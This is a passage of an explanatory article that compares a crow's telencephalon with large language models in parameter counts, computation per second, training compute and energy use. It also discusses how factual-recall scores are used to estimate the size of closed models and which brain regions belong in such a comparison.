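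This floor mattered because small models tend to guess when they don't know an answer, so on the hard tiers they lose far more points than they earn. Benjamin and Lawrence found that models under 1 billion parameters scored about 0.05 on average with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models over 500 billion parameters fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. Removing the floor therefore made the line almost twice as steep, so the same difference in score implies a smaller difference in size. If one model scores 10 points more than another, its estimated size is 4.8 times the other's on the original line and 2.3 times on the steeper one.

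The second correction concerned the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about a researcher who shares a name with others in the same field. Another was about which country contains Cape Simpson, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although there are capes of that name in Alaska and Antarctica. Large models lost points on these questions for arguably correct answers.

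With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The table shows the estimate under different choices, including several combinations that Li calculated in a reply to the replication and in the revised paper.

| Version | Points for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, April 2026 | −1 | yes | 9.7 trillion |
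| Li's reply | −1 | yes | 8.8 trillion |
| Li's reply | −1 | no | 1.9 trillion |
| Li's reply | 0 | makes no difference | 7.6 trillion |
| Replication, without ambiguous questions | −1 | no | 1.5 trillion |
| Revised paper | −1 | yes | 4.9 trillion |
| Revised paper | −1 | no | 1.5 trillion |
| Revised paper, main result | 0 | makes no difference | 4.7 trillion |

Most of the drop comes from removing the floor, which in Li's reply lowers the estimate from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion parameters with the questions unchanged. The ambiguous questions presumably explain much of the remaining fall to 1.5 trillion. They matter less when wrong answers aren't penalized; when Li removed 89 of them in the revised paper, the estimates for the leading closed models changed by less than 5%.

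Removing the floor may not improve the estimate, because the line then fits the open-weight models less well. Size explains 82% of the variation in their scores instead of 92%, and the margin of error grows from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. One LessWrong reader objected that any scoring formula is arbitrary, so it makes little sense to prefer one that predicts known sizes worse. Benjamin and Lawrence took GPT-5.5's drop to 1.5 trillion as a sign that the method is too sensitive to such choices, not as the model's true size.

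Li largely agreed. AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review, and Li wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers. Tier averages then can't be negative, so they don't need a floor, and there is one less setting that could be tuned to give a plausible answer. That is a sensible reason to drop the penalty, but doing so doesn't determine the estimate, since Li's reply also dropped it and got 7.6 trillion parameters. Removing ambiguous questions made little difference, so most of the fall to 4.7 trillion must have come from other changes, perhaps to the set of models used to fit the line.

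### What the facts suggest about Mythos

Li's revised paper estimates that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. This appears to be the only published estimate for a Mythos-class model. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 7% chance that Fable 5 has 10 trillion parameters or more.

That chance is probably too low, because Anthropic's models often decline to answer when they are unsure, and a refusal counts the same as ignorance. Taken at face value, Li's results would mean that Claude Opus shrank from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li attributes the decline mainly to more frequent refusals. Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers favour cautious models. Under the harshest rule Li tried, the estimate for Fable 5 rises to 5.8 trillion, with about a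 one in five chance of 10 trillion or more.

Both figures also rely on extending the line well beyond the models used to fit it. Of those models, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was clearly above 1 trillion, and letting it reason before answering raised its score by 17 points, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, now offers a better test. On Li's line, it should answer about 79% of the questions. If it scored well below that, the line would be too steep at the top, and the estimates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would be too low.

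Another check is to compare the two methods on the same models. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of Li's questions and GPT-4o answered 65.4%, so the formula gives estimates of 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. The GPT-4o estimate is about twice Erdil's, a difference within the margins of error of both. The GPT-4 estimate is about a third of the rumoured 1.8 trillion, which is only just within the margin of error.

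The estimates differ more on the relative size of the two models. Price and speed suggested that GPT-4o was an eighth the size of GPT-4, while factual knowledge suggests that it was nearly two thirds. Both could be right if GPT-4o had few active parameters but a large total. OpenAI may also have trained it to store more facts per parameter, although Li found no general tendency for newer open-weight models to store more facts at a given size.

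### Total or active parameters?

Across 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%. This is some evidence for using total rather than active parameters when comparing a model's size with a brain's.

Benjamin and Lawrence pointed out that this gap exaggerates the difference. Most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a quantity that varies so little can't explain much variation in anything else. When they compared prediction errors in the first version's data instead, the typical error using active parameters was only about 13% larger, a factor of 1.69 compared with 1.49.

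A comparison with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, is more convincing. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The line Li fitted to dense models predicts a score of 47% for a model with 32 billion parameters and 70% for one with 1 trillion. Li's separate line for mixture-of-experts models predicts 72% for a model with 1 trillion parameters in total. For recalling facts, such a model therefore behaves like a dense model of its full size, or perhaps a slightly larger one. Benjamin and Lawrence reached the same conclusion for models with 600 billion parameters in total.

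DeepSeek's two V4 models fit this pattern. Given more time to reason, the Flash version comes close to the Pro version on reasoning tasks, but DeepSeek says it remains slightly behind on pure knowledge because it is smaller. This is weaker evidence because Flash has fewer total parameters and fewer active parameters than Pro.

Total parameters are the right number to compare with synapses, because both counts include those not in use at a given moment. A crow's telencephalon has an estimated 3.8 trillion synapses. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 74% as many parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 42%. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2.6 times as many. Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters are less than 3% of the synapse count.

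## How much computation does each perform?

If each spike arriving at a synapse and each use of a weight counts as one operation, a crow's brain and a large language model do similar amounts of computation per second. Spikes reach the synapses of a carrion crow's telencephalon about 3 trillion times a second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writing one answer at 50 tokens a second, uses its weights about 2.5 trillion times a second. Training a large model, however, takes tens to thousands of times as much arithmetic as a crow's brain does in ten years. Both comparisons depend on how much work a brain does for each spike, and researchers' estimates of that differ by far more than a factor of a thousand.

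### From a stored number to an operation

A language model uses its parameters only when it processes tokens, so its computation per second depends on how fast it runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, which it uses for each token. At 50 tokens a second, that makes 2.45 trillion parameter uses a second. At two FLOP per use, the model performs 4.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s. It would perform half as many at 25 tokens a second and none when idle.

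A synapse is mostly idle between spikes. Each spike that arrives slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The number of these events per second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. The crow's telencephalon has roughly 4 trillion synapses, so at 0.7 spikes a second, an average for human neurons, it would have about 2.8 trillion events per second.

The crow therefore has only slightly more events per second than the model, even though it has far more synapses than the model has active parameters. The model uses each active parameter 50 times a second, while a typical crow synapse receives less than one spike a second.

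### Four ways to estimate a brain's computation

The most thorough attempt to put a brain's work into FLOP/s is about humans. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. Such an estimate doesn't establish how many FLOP/s the brain itself performs, or the minimum a computer would need.

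Carlsmith's mechanistic method estimates the brain's computation from the activity of its parts. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at each synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One FLOP can be enough because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so a computer only has to add the synapse's strength to the cell's voltage. By contrast, an artificial unit's input can take many values, so the computer has to multiply before it adds. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for learning and for details such as the rise and fall of current through a synapse over about 20 milliseconds. One earlier estimate allowed 40 FLOP for that current.

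The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina. It has about a million output cells, and he assumed that each sends a signal about its patch of the image ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, so the whole retina needed a billion a second. The human brain is between a thousand and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses, and scaling up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Newer neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more arithmetic, and scaling up their computation gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave these figures less weight, partly because the retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain and because the networks may be larger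 than the job requires.

Physics provides an upper bound on the brain's computation, an approach Carlsmith calls the limit method. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many FLOP/s. Carlsmith cites an earlier calculation by Anders Sandberg that puts the limit at about 2 × 10²² bits a second.

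The communication method is based on how fast signals move through the brain. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many connections signals cross each second and compared this with supercomputers. When searching a large network, supercomputers follow about 1.7 billion connections per trillion FLOP. Carlsmith reports the result but did not vet it.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a human brain |
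|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Computer models of the retina | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | Power use and Landauer's principle | at most about 10²² |
| Communication | Signals crossing connections | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He described these numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations in an unsettled science.

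### Counting spikes in a crow

The mechanistic method is the easiest to apply to a crow because it needs only a synapse count and a firing rate. If each of 4 trillion synapses receives 0.7 spikes a second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 2.8 × 10¹² to 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The rate of 0.7 is for human neurons and comes from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing. The rates recorded in crows are higher. In the crows that had to remember numbers of dots, Ditz and colleagues found that the probable excitatory cells fired at a median of 1.83 spikes a second before the dots appeared, and the probable inhibitory ones at 3.82. The average, weighted by how common the two groups were, is about 2.2. *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* (Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder, 2018) reported a median of 2.4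 for the same region, the nidopallium caudolaterale, and 5.9 for the hippocampus.

These rates are probably too high for an average over the whole telencephalon. An electrode detects a neuron by its spikes, so researchers easily miss neurons that seldom fire. The hippocampus study also left out every neuron that averaged 0.5 spikes a second or less. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. The brain's energy use also suggests a lower average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that if every neuron in a human brain fired 1.8 times a second, the spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He put the average for the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second.

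Pigeons also have a nidopallium caudolaterale, but their neurons seem to fire much less often. *Stimulus-Response-Outcome Coding in the Pigeon Nidopallium Caudolaterale* reports a mean of 0.47 spikes a second between events in the task, and a median of 0.18, for 49 neurons in five birds. The difference might come from the species, the tasks or the way each team chose its neurons. At the pigeon's mean, the crow's lower figure drops to 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and at 2.2 spikes a second it rises to 8.8 × 10¹². These results differ less than fivefold, while the range in FLOP per spike is a hundredfold.

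As a check, Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, can be scaled down by synapse count. *AI Impacts' Scale of the Human Brain* gives humans 180 to 320 trillion synapses, or 45 to 80 times the crow's 4 trillion. Dividing by those ratios gives the crow 1.3 to 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the middle of the range from counting spikes.

The neurons add computation too, because each combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. Here Carlsmith counts time steps instead of spikes, since a computer may have to check each neuron many times a second even if it rarely fires. The option that needs the least computation is a simple threshold like the toy network's, applied every 10 milliseconds, which takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A simplified spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13,000. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close during a spike,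 take 1.2 million. For the crow's 820 million telencephalic neurons, the totals are 8 × 10¹⁰, 1.1 × 10¹³ and 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The synapses therefore account for most of the computation if the neurons are simple, but the most detailed of these three models would need more arithmetic than the highest estimate for the synapses. Carlsmith considers that model more detailed than necessary for reproducing what a brain can do. If he is right, 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s remains a fair range for the crow's telencephalon.

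### What a model does in a second

DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs 4.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of the crow's range. The crow's brain performs a little over half as much computation as the model if each spike counts as one FLOP, and 57 times as much if each spike counts as 100. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, needs 1.04 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to run at the same speed as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

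These figures are for a model writing a single answer at about the speed companies offer for their larger models. Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process many tokens at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP to read a 100,000-token document, excluding the extra arithmetic for relating each token to earlier ones. A crow's telencephalon would take between 35 seconds and an hour to do that much computation, and the chips in a data centre can do it far faster.

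One copy of the weights can also serve many people at once. With a thousand users, DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs 4.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than the crow on any of the counts so far. A figure for a model's computation per second therefore has to include the number of users and how fast the model answers them.

### Ten years of life and one training run

A training run is easier to compare because it has a definite total. For each token, the program first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes two FLOP per active parameter. It then works backwards through the layers, doing one multiplication and one addition per weight to pass the error to the previous layer, and another of each to calculate how the weight should change. This adds four FLOP, for a total of six per active parameter per token.

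Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2 would have to write at 50 tokens a second for about 29,000 years to use as much arithmetic as its training did. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30 trillion tokens would take 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 2.8 × 10¹² to 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a crow's telencephalon performs 9 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10²² FLOP in ten years (about 316 million seconds). Training Kimi K2 took 34 to 3,400 times as much computation, and training the larger model would take 100 to 10,000 times as much.

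The crow's total is high in one respect, because it includes everything the telencephalon does in ten years, whether or not the bird learns from it. But it leaves out the evolution that shaped the crow's brain before it hatched, while a model's weights start out random. Nobody knows how to express evolution's contribution in FLOP, and a fair comparison might have to add some of it to the crow's total.

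The gap in arithmetic may also reflect what is scarce for crows and for AI companies. A crow has only a few years of experience to learn from, so it makes sense for it to have many connections and learn as much as it can from each example. AI companies have trillions of tokens and, as Erdil pointed out, can save money by training smaller models for longer.

### Dating advanced AI from a brain

Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's estimate to help his colleague Ajeya Cotra forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 draft report starts from an estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain and assumes that a transformative model might need ten times as much to run.

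Estimating the computation needed for training was harder, and Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought that artificial networks learn less efficiently than people and raised this to about 10²⁷. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined the size of a brain-like model with trends in how much data networks need. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

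Training runs have since passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2 used three times as much, and the forum guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos 5 would put it at the adjusted figure. Models have become far more capable over the same period but have not yet changed the economy on the scale Cotra had in mind. A human lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough by itself, though Cotra had given this anchor little weight.

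Cotra may have been too cautious about other inputs. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years, but researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months. In 2022, she brought her median forecast forward to about 2040. The brain estimate was only one of her inputs, and changing any of them could move the forecast by a few years.

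### Does counting spikes miss most of the work?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's best guess. They argue that lower estimates based on counting spikes understate what a brain does. Ari Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and Ted Sanders has one in applied physics. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, and their estimate is one of their reasons for doubting that computers will soon do nearly all human work as cheaply as people do.

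Scaling their figure down by the number of synapses gives the crow's telencephalon 1.3 × 10¹⁸ to 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If they are right, ten years of crow life would take at least 130 times as much arithmetic as training Kimi K2.

Carlsmith had already listed kinds of computation that an estimate might miss, including updates to synapses between spikes. If a computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, even when no spike arrived, a human brain would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and a crow's telencephalon 4 × 10¹⁵. But he saw no need for these constant updates as long as a synapse's strength stays the same between spikes.

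Estimates that account for computation in dendrites can be much higher. The seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to copy a rat neuron needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so a human brain with one such network per neuron would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith took this as a sign of possible hidden complexity but suspected that a smaller network would be enough. Spieler and colleagues later proved him right by copying the same cell with 5,329 parameters. That copy needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s, at two FLOP per parameter every millisecond, which lowers the estimate to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a human brain and 8.7 × 10¹⁵ for a crow's.

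Much of the remaining computation would have to come from chemistry, such as the molecular machinery inside synapses or the chemicals that neurons release into surrounding tissue. Carlsmith doubted that these processes add much, because most are slow or affect many cells at once. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of certain signalling molecules. Glia may also process information, but a human brain has only about as many glia as neurons, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Learning is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows which rules synapses follow. Most of the rules Carlsmith reviewed fit within his limit of 100 FLOP per spike, but a synapse could be following one that needs more.

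Counting the activity of small parts can also lead to an overestimate. Carlsmith tried the mechanistic method on NVIDIA's V100, a chip whose real speed is known. It has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip does about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times less. Groups of neurons may be redundant in a similar way. One study that Carlsmith cites suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

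Energy is another difficulty for the higher figure. A brain that performed 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts would have 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each FLOP, enough to erase only about seven bits at the thermodynamic minimum. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and neurons use 100,000 to 100 million times that minimum. This does not rule the figure out, because a brain need not work by erasing bits as a digital chip does. Some physical processes take little energy in the brain but many operations to simulate on a computer. In that case, 10²¹ FLOP/s would be the computation needed to simulate a brain, and performing the same tasks might take much less.

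Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AI able to do nearly all human work would need an amount of computation within a factor of 10,000 of their brain estimate. The lower end of that range is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The table shows the computation of a crow's telencephalon under the different ways of counting, and compares ten years of it with the 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Kimi K2.

| Way of counting | Crow, FLOP/s | Crow, ten years | Kimi K2's training, relative to the crow |
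|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per spike at each synapse | 2.8 × 10¹² | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | 3,400 times as much |
| 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8.8 × 10²² | 34 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for each neuron | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 times |
| 1 FLOP per synapse every millisecond | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 times |
| Smallest copy of a rat neuron, Spieler and colleagues | 8.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about the same |
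| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low end | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1/130 |
| Seven-layer copy, Beniaguev and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 1/1,700 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high end | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10²⁷ | 1/2,300 |

The model's training matches or exceeds the crow in the first five rows, and the evidence for the last three rows is weaker. The seven-layer network is a very inefficient copy of the cell, and the figures from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require a large amount of work that nobody has yet identified. The comparison of arithmetic per second is less clear-cut. A model writing a single answer matches the crow in the first row, and the crow is ahead in all the others.

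### Energy per operation

Estimates of a brain's efficiency depend on the same dispute, because its power use is known much better than the number of operations it performs. Olin-Ammentorp counted each spike at each synapse as one operation. By that count, a human brain with 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, 0.7 spikes a second and a power use of 20 watts performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he used fall below that range, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach its lower end. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who think the brain does vastly more computation on the same 20 watts, estimated that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less efficient than a brain.

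Any estimate for the crow is a rough guess. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and uses about 13 milliwatts per gram. At that rate, the crow's 5.0-gram telencephalon would use 0.07 watts and perform about 40 trillion synaptic operations per joule. This is slightly above the human range because the crow is estimated to have more synapses per gram. Tissue with more synapses may well need more power, which would shrink the crow's advantage.

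People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt human brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA chips and found that the models used less energy per word. The brain's 6 joules also power seeing, hearing and running the body, but he counts them all because a person cannot switch those functions off.

The models achieve this result through batching, which means answering many users at once. Moving the weights from memory to the processor takes energy, but one load serves all the users in a batch. If loading the weights takes k joules and the arithmetic for one user takes m, each token takes m + k/b joules in a batch of b users. For example, if k is 10 and m is 0.5, each token takes 10.5 joules for a single user but 1 joule in a batch of 20. A brain stores its synaptic strengths where it uses them, so it can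 work efficiently for a single animal.

The crow's energy advantage is largest for learning. At 0.07 watts, its brain uses about 6 kilowatt-hours in ten years. Training Kimi K2 would have taken about 240,000 kilowatt-hours, or 40,000 times as much, if Moonshot AI's chips had performed 3.5 trillion operations per joule, which is more than most of the surveyed chips achieve. Most of that gap comes from the difference in the number of operations if each spike counts as one FLOP, but from the difference in energy per operation if each spike counts as 100.

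## Which parts of a crow's brain belong in the comparison?

A crow uses its brain to see, fly, keep its balance and run its body, while a language model mostly handles text. Counting only the regions that combine information from several senses gives a carrion crow about 2.6 trillion synapses to compare with a model's parameters. That is two thirds of the 3.8 trillion estimated for its telencephalon, so leaving out the other regions changes the result less than the uncertainty about synapses per neuron does. Excluding them is also hard to justify, because a crow may reason largely with the information they supply.

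### Matching a region to a task

Beren argued for comparing parts of brains in the same 2022 post that estimated the human brain's size at 10 to 30 trillion parameters. A language model does only one of a brain's many jobs, so Beren compared it with Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the parts of the human cortex that specialise in language. These make up three of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%. Beren estimated that they contain 400 to 700 million neurons, which at 1,000 synapses each is equivalent to 400 to 700 billion parameters. (Six percent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons would be 960 million, so the estimate is on the low side.) Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, falls within that range, and Beren thought the language models of the time were about as good with language as people are, to within a factor of ten.

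For vision and hearing, the same method gives estimates far larger than the models that do those tasks. Vision takes up about 30% of the human cortex, or 3 to 5 trillion parameters by Beren's rule. Beren put the vision models of 2022 at between 100 million and 12 billion, and they could already recognise and generate images well. Hearing takes up about 7%, or 700 billion to 1 trillion parameters, but OpenAI's Whisper, with 1.2 billion, transcribed speech almost as well as a person. Beren suggested that artificial networks might be more efficient at these tasks, or that the brain might be doing something harder, such as interpreting a moving scene. The sizes matched for only one task out of three, which is weak support for the idea that a brain region and a model should be the same size if they do the same job.

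A crow has no region for reading or writing text, so the comparison usually uses its less specialized associative areas. These areas combine signals that other regions have already processed.

### The telencephalon, region by region

Ströckens and colleagues counted the neurons in each of six parts of the telencephalon. The table's figures are based on twice their counts for one hemisphere of a carrion crow and an assumed 4,700 synapses per neuron in every part.

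| Region | Main role | Neurons | Share | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nidopallium | Mostly associative | 365 million | 45% | 1.7 trillion |
| Mesopallium | Associative | 179 million | 22% | 0.8 trillion |
| Subpallium | Selecting and learning actions | 148 million | 18% | 0.7 trillion |
| Hyperpallium | Vision, some touch | 97 million | 12% | 0.5 trillion |
| Hippocampal formation | Finding the way | 17 million | 2% | 0.08 trillion |
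| Arcopallium and amygdala | Movement, emotion | 14 million | 2% | 0.06 trillion |

The mesopallium and nidopallium together have 544 million neurons and about 2.6 trillion synapses. They make up two thirds of the telencephalon's weight, so multiplying their volume by the finch's synapse density gives the same synapse count.

The mesopallium gets no signals directly from the senses and sends none out of the telencephalon. The nidopallium is less clear-cut, because about 7% of its volume is the first to receive signals from the eyes, the ears and the trigeminal nerve, which carries touch from the beak. Ströckens and colleagues could not cut these parts out reliably, so they warn that their count of associative neurons is too high. If neurons are spread evenly through the nidopallium, removing the 7% takes away 26 million neurons and leaves 2.4 trillion synapses.

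The subpallium arguably belongs in the comparison too. Across the six bird species in the study, its neuron count correlated closely with those of the mesopallium (r² = 0.85) and the nidopallium (0.88), but less closely with that of the hyperpallium (0.49). Ströckens and colleagues suggest that the associative areas and the striatum, which is part of the subpallium, work together in loops when a bird decides what to do. Including the subpallium brings the total to 3.3 trillion synapses, or 84% of those in the telencephalon.

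The rest of the brain matters less. *Tool-Making New Caledonian Crows Have Large Associative Brain Areas* (Mehlhorn, Hunt and colleagues, 2010) lists the volumes of 15 brain regions in five carrion crows. Everything outside the telencephalon measured about 2,040 cubic millimetres, 28% of the telencephalon's volume. Even at the finch's synapse density, it would add at most about 1.6 trillion synapses.

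These volumes also suggest that the estimate for the telencephalon could be too low. The telencephalon averaged about 7,170 cubic millimetres, about 50% more than the 4,800 calculated from Ströckens and colleagues' weights, possibly because their tissue had shrunk during preparation. At the finch's synapse density, the larger volume would hold 5.7 trillion synapses, including 3.9 trillion in the mesopallium and nidopallium. The finch tissue may also have shrunk, which would lower these numbers. The associative share is two thirds in both studies, so it is more reliable than either total.

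### Can reasoning be separated from seeing and moving?

The case for leaving out sensory areas is that they can grow without making an animal any better at solving problems. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues mention stereoscopic vision in primates and an electric sense in some fish as changes that may by themselves explain a larger brain (*Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, 2023). Among birds, the ostrich is an example. It has the largest eyes of any land vertebrate, and its hyperpallium weighs eight times as much as a carrion crow's and has slightly more neurons. But the crow has more than twice as many neurons as the ostrich in the mesopallium and nidopallium.

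One argument against leaving out the regions for perception and movement is that a crow's reasoning may consist of perceptual and motor processing. In *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*, Kersten, Moll and colleagues (2024) traced the connections of a region that crows use for working memory, planning and judging quantities. They injected the region with two kinds of dye. One travels from the ends of axons back to their cell bodies, showing where the region's inputs come from, and the other travels forward along axons, showing where its outputs go. Ten days later, they sliced the brains and mapped where the dyes had gone.

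The sensory inputs came from areas that handle sight, sound and touch, all at least one step beyond the point where those signals enter the telencephalon. Another input came from the front of the hippocampal formation, where other birds have cells that respond to the animal's location. Kersten and colleagues suggest that this connection could help a crow when it hides food. The strongest output went to a part of the arcopallium that resembles the motor cortex of mammals and probably helps control the head and neck.

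The region of a crow's brain most involved in reasoning receives processed information about sight, sound, touch and location, and much of its output controls movement. An anatomical boundary separates this region from the first sensory areas, and one could use it to decide what to count. Leaving out the hyperpallium would be reasonable if a crow could plan equally well without the information it supplies, but the wiring gives no reason to think it could.

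Tool use makes it even harder to decide which regions to include. New Caledonian crows make hooks and probes from twigs and leaves, and Mehlhorn and colleagues compared their brains with those of carrion crows, jays and sparrows. For their body weight, the New Caledonian crows had a larger mesopallium. They also had a larger striatum and pallidum, which help to select and learn actions, and a larger tegmentum, which contains motor centres and many sensory ones. The study included only five New Caledonian crows, so this evidence is only suggestive.

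The toolmaking New Caledonian crow has less associative tissue than the carrion crow in absolute terms. Its mesopallium measures about 1,160 cubic millimetres, compared with about 1,400 in the carrion crow. Its mesopallium is larger relative to body weight only because it weighs 277 grams and the carrion crow weighs 467.

### Do researchers correct for skin?

The Hacker News commenter who compared Mythos 5 with a crow had a correction of this kind in mind, writing that touch takes up so much of a brain that researchers use skin area to compare animals fairly. The usual correction is for body weight and was never a measurement of touch, though there is a real idea behind the comment.

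Larger animals have larger brains, and *Digitized endocasts and brains* attributes about 80% of the variance in brain size to body size. The psychologist Harry Jerison fitted a curve to the brain and body weights of many species. As Aboitiz (2017), in *A Matter of Size*, explains, Jerison found that a mammal's brain grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its body. The encephalisation quotient, or EQ, divides the actual weight of a brain by the weight that this curve predicts. With both weights in grams, Jerison's formula for mammals is:

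EQ = brain weight ÷ (0.12 × body weight^(2/3))

The predicted brain weight for a 65-kilogram person is 194 grams. The actual weight is about 1,350 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.

The power of two thirds suggests a link to skin because the surface area of a solid that keeps its shape grows as the two-thirds power of its volume. For example, doubling the sides of a cube makes its surface four times as large and its volume eight times as large, and 8^(2/3) is 4. Jerison therefore speculated that brain size has to increase with the number of sensory receptors in the skin, and the commenter's claim probably comes from this.

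A 1981 analysis by Robert Martin replaced the exponent of two thirds with three quarters, which matches the way an animal's resting energy use grows with its weight. The difference is small, since doubling the body multiplies the predicted brain by 1.59 under the old exponent and 1.68 under the new one, but the change removes the geometric reason for bringing in skin. The energy explanation has been challenged too. According to Aboitiz, a 1988 study found no relationship between energy use and brain size after removing the effect of body size, and the length of growth before birth fits the mammalian data better. Reid still defends the idea about surfaces in *Mammalian Brain Surface Scales One-to-One to Body Surface*, but two surfaces can grow together without touch being the reason.

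The four species Mehlhorn and colleagues studied don't follow the two-thirds rule either. Brain size increased with body weight to the power of 0.82. The exponent was 0.62 for the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, and 0.96 for the mesopallium. But three of the four species belong to the crow family and the only small one is a sparrow, so these exponents may partly reflect how crows differ from sparrows.

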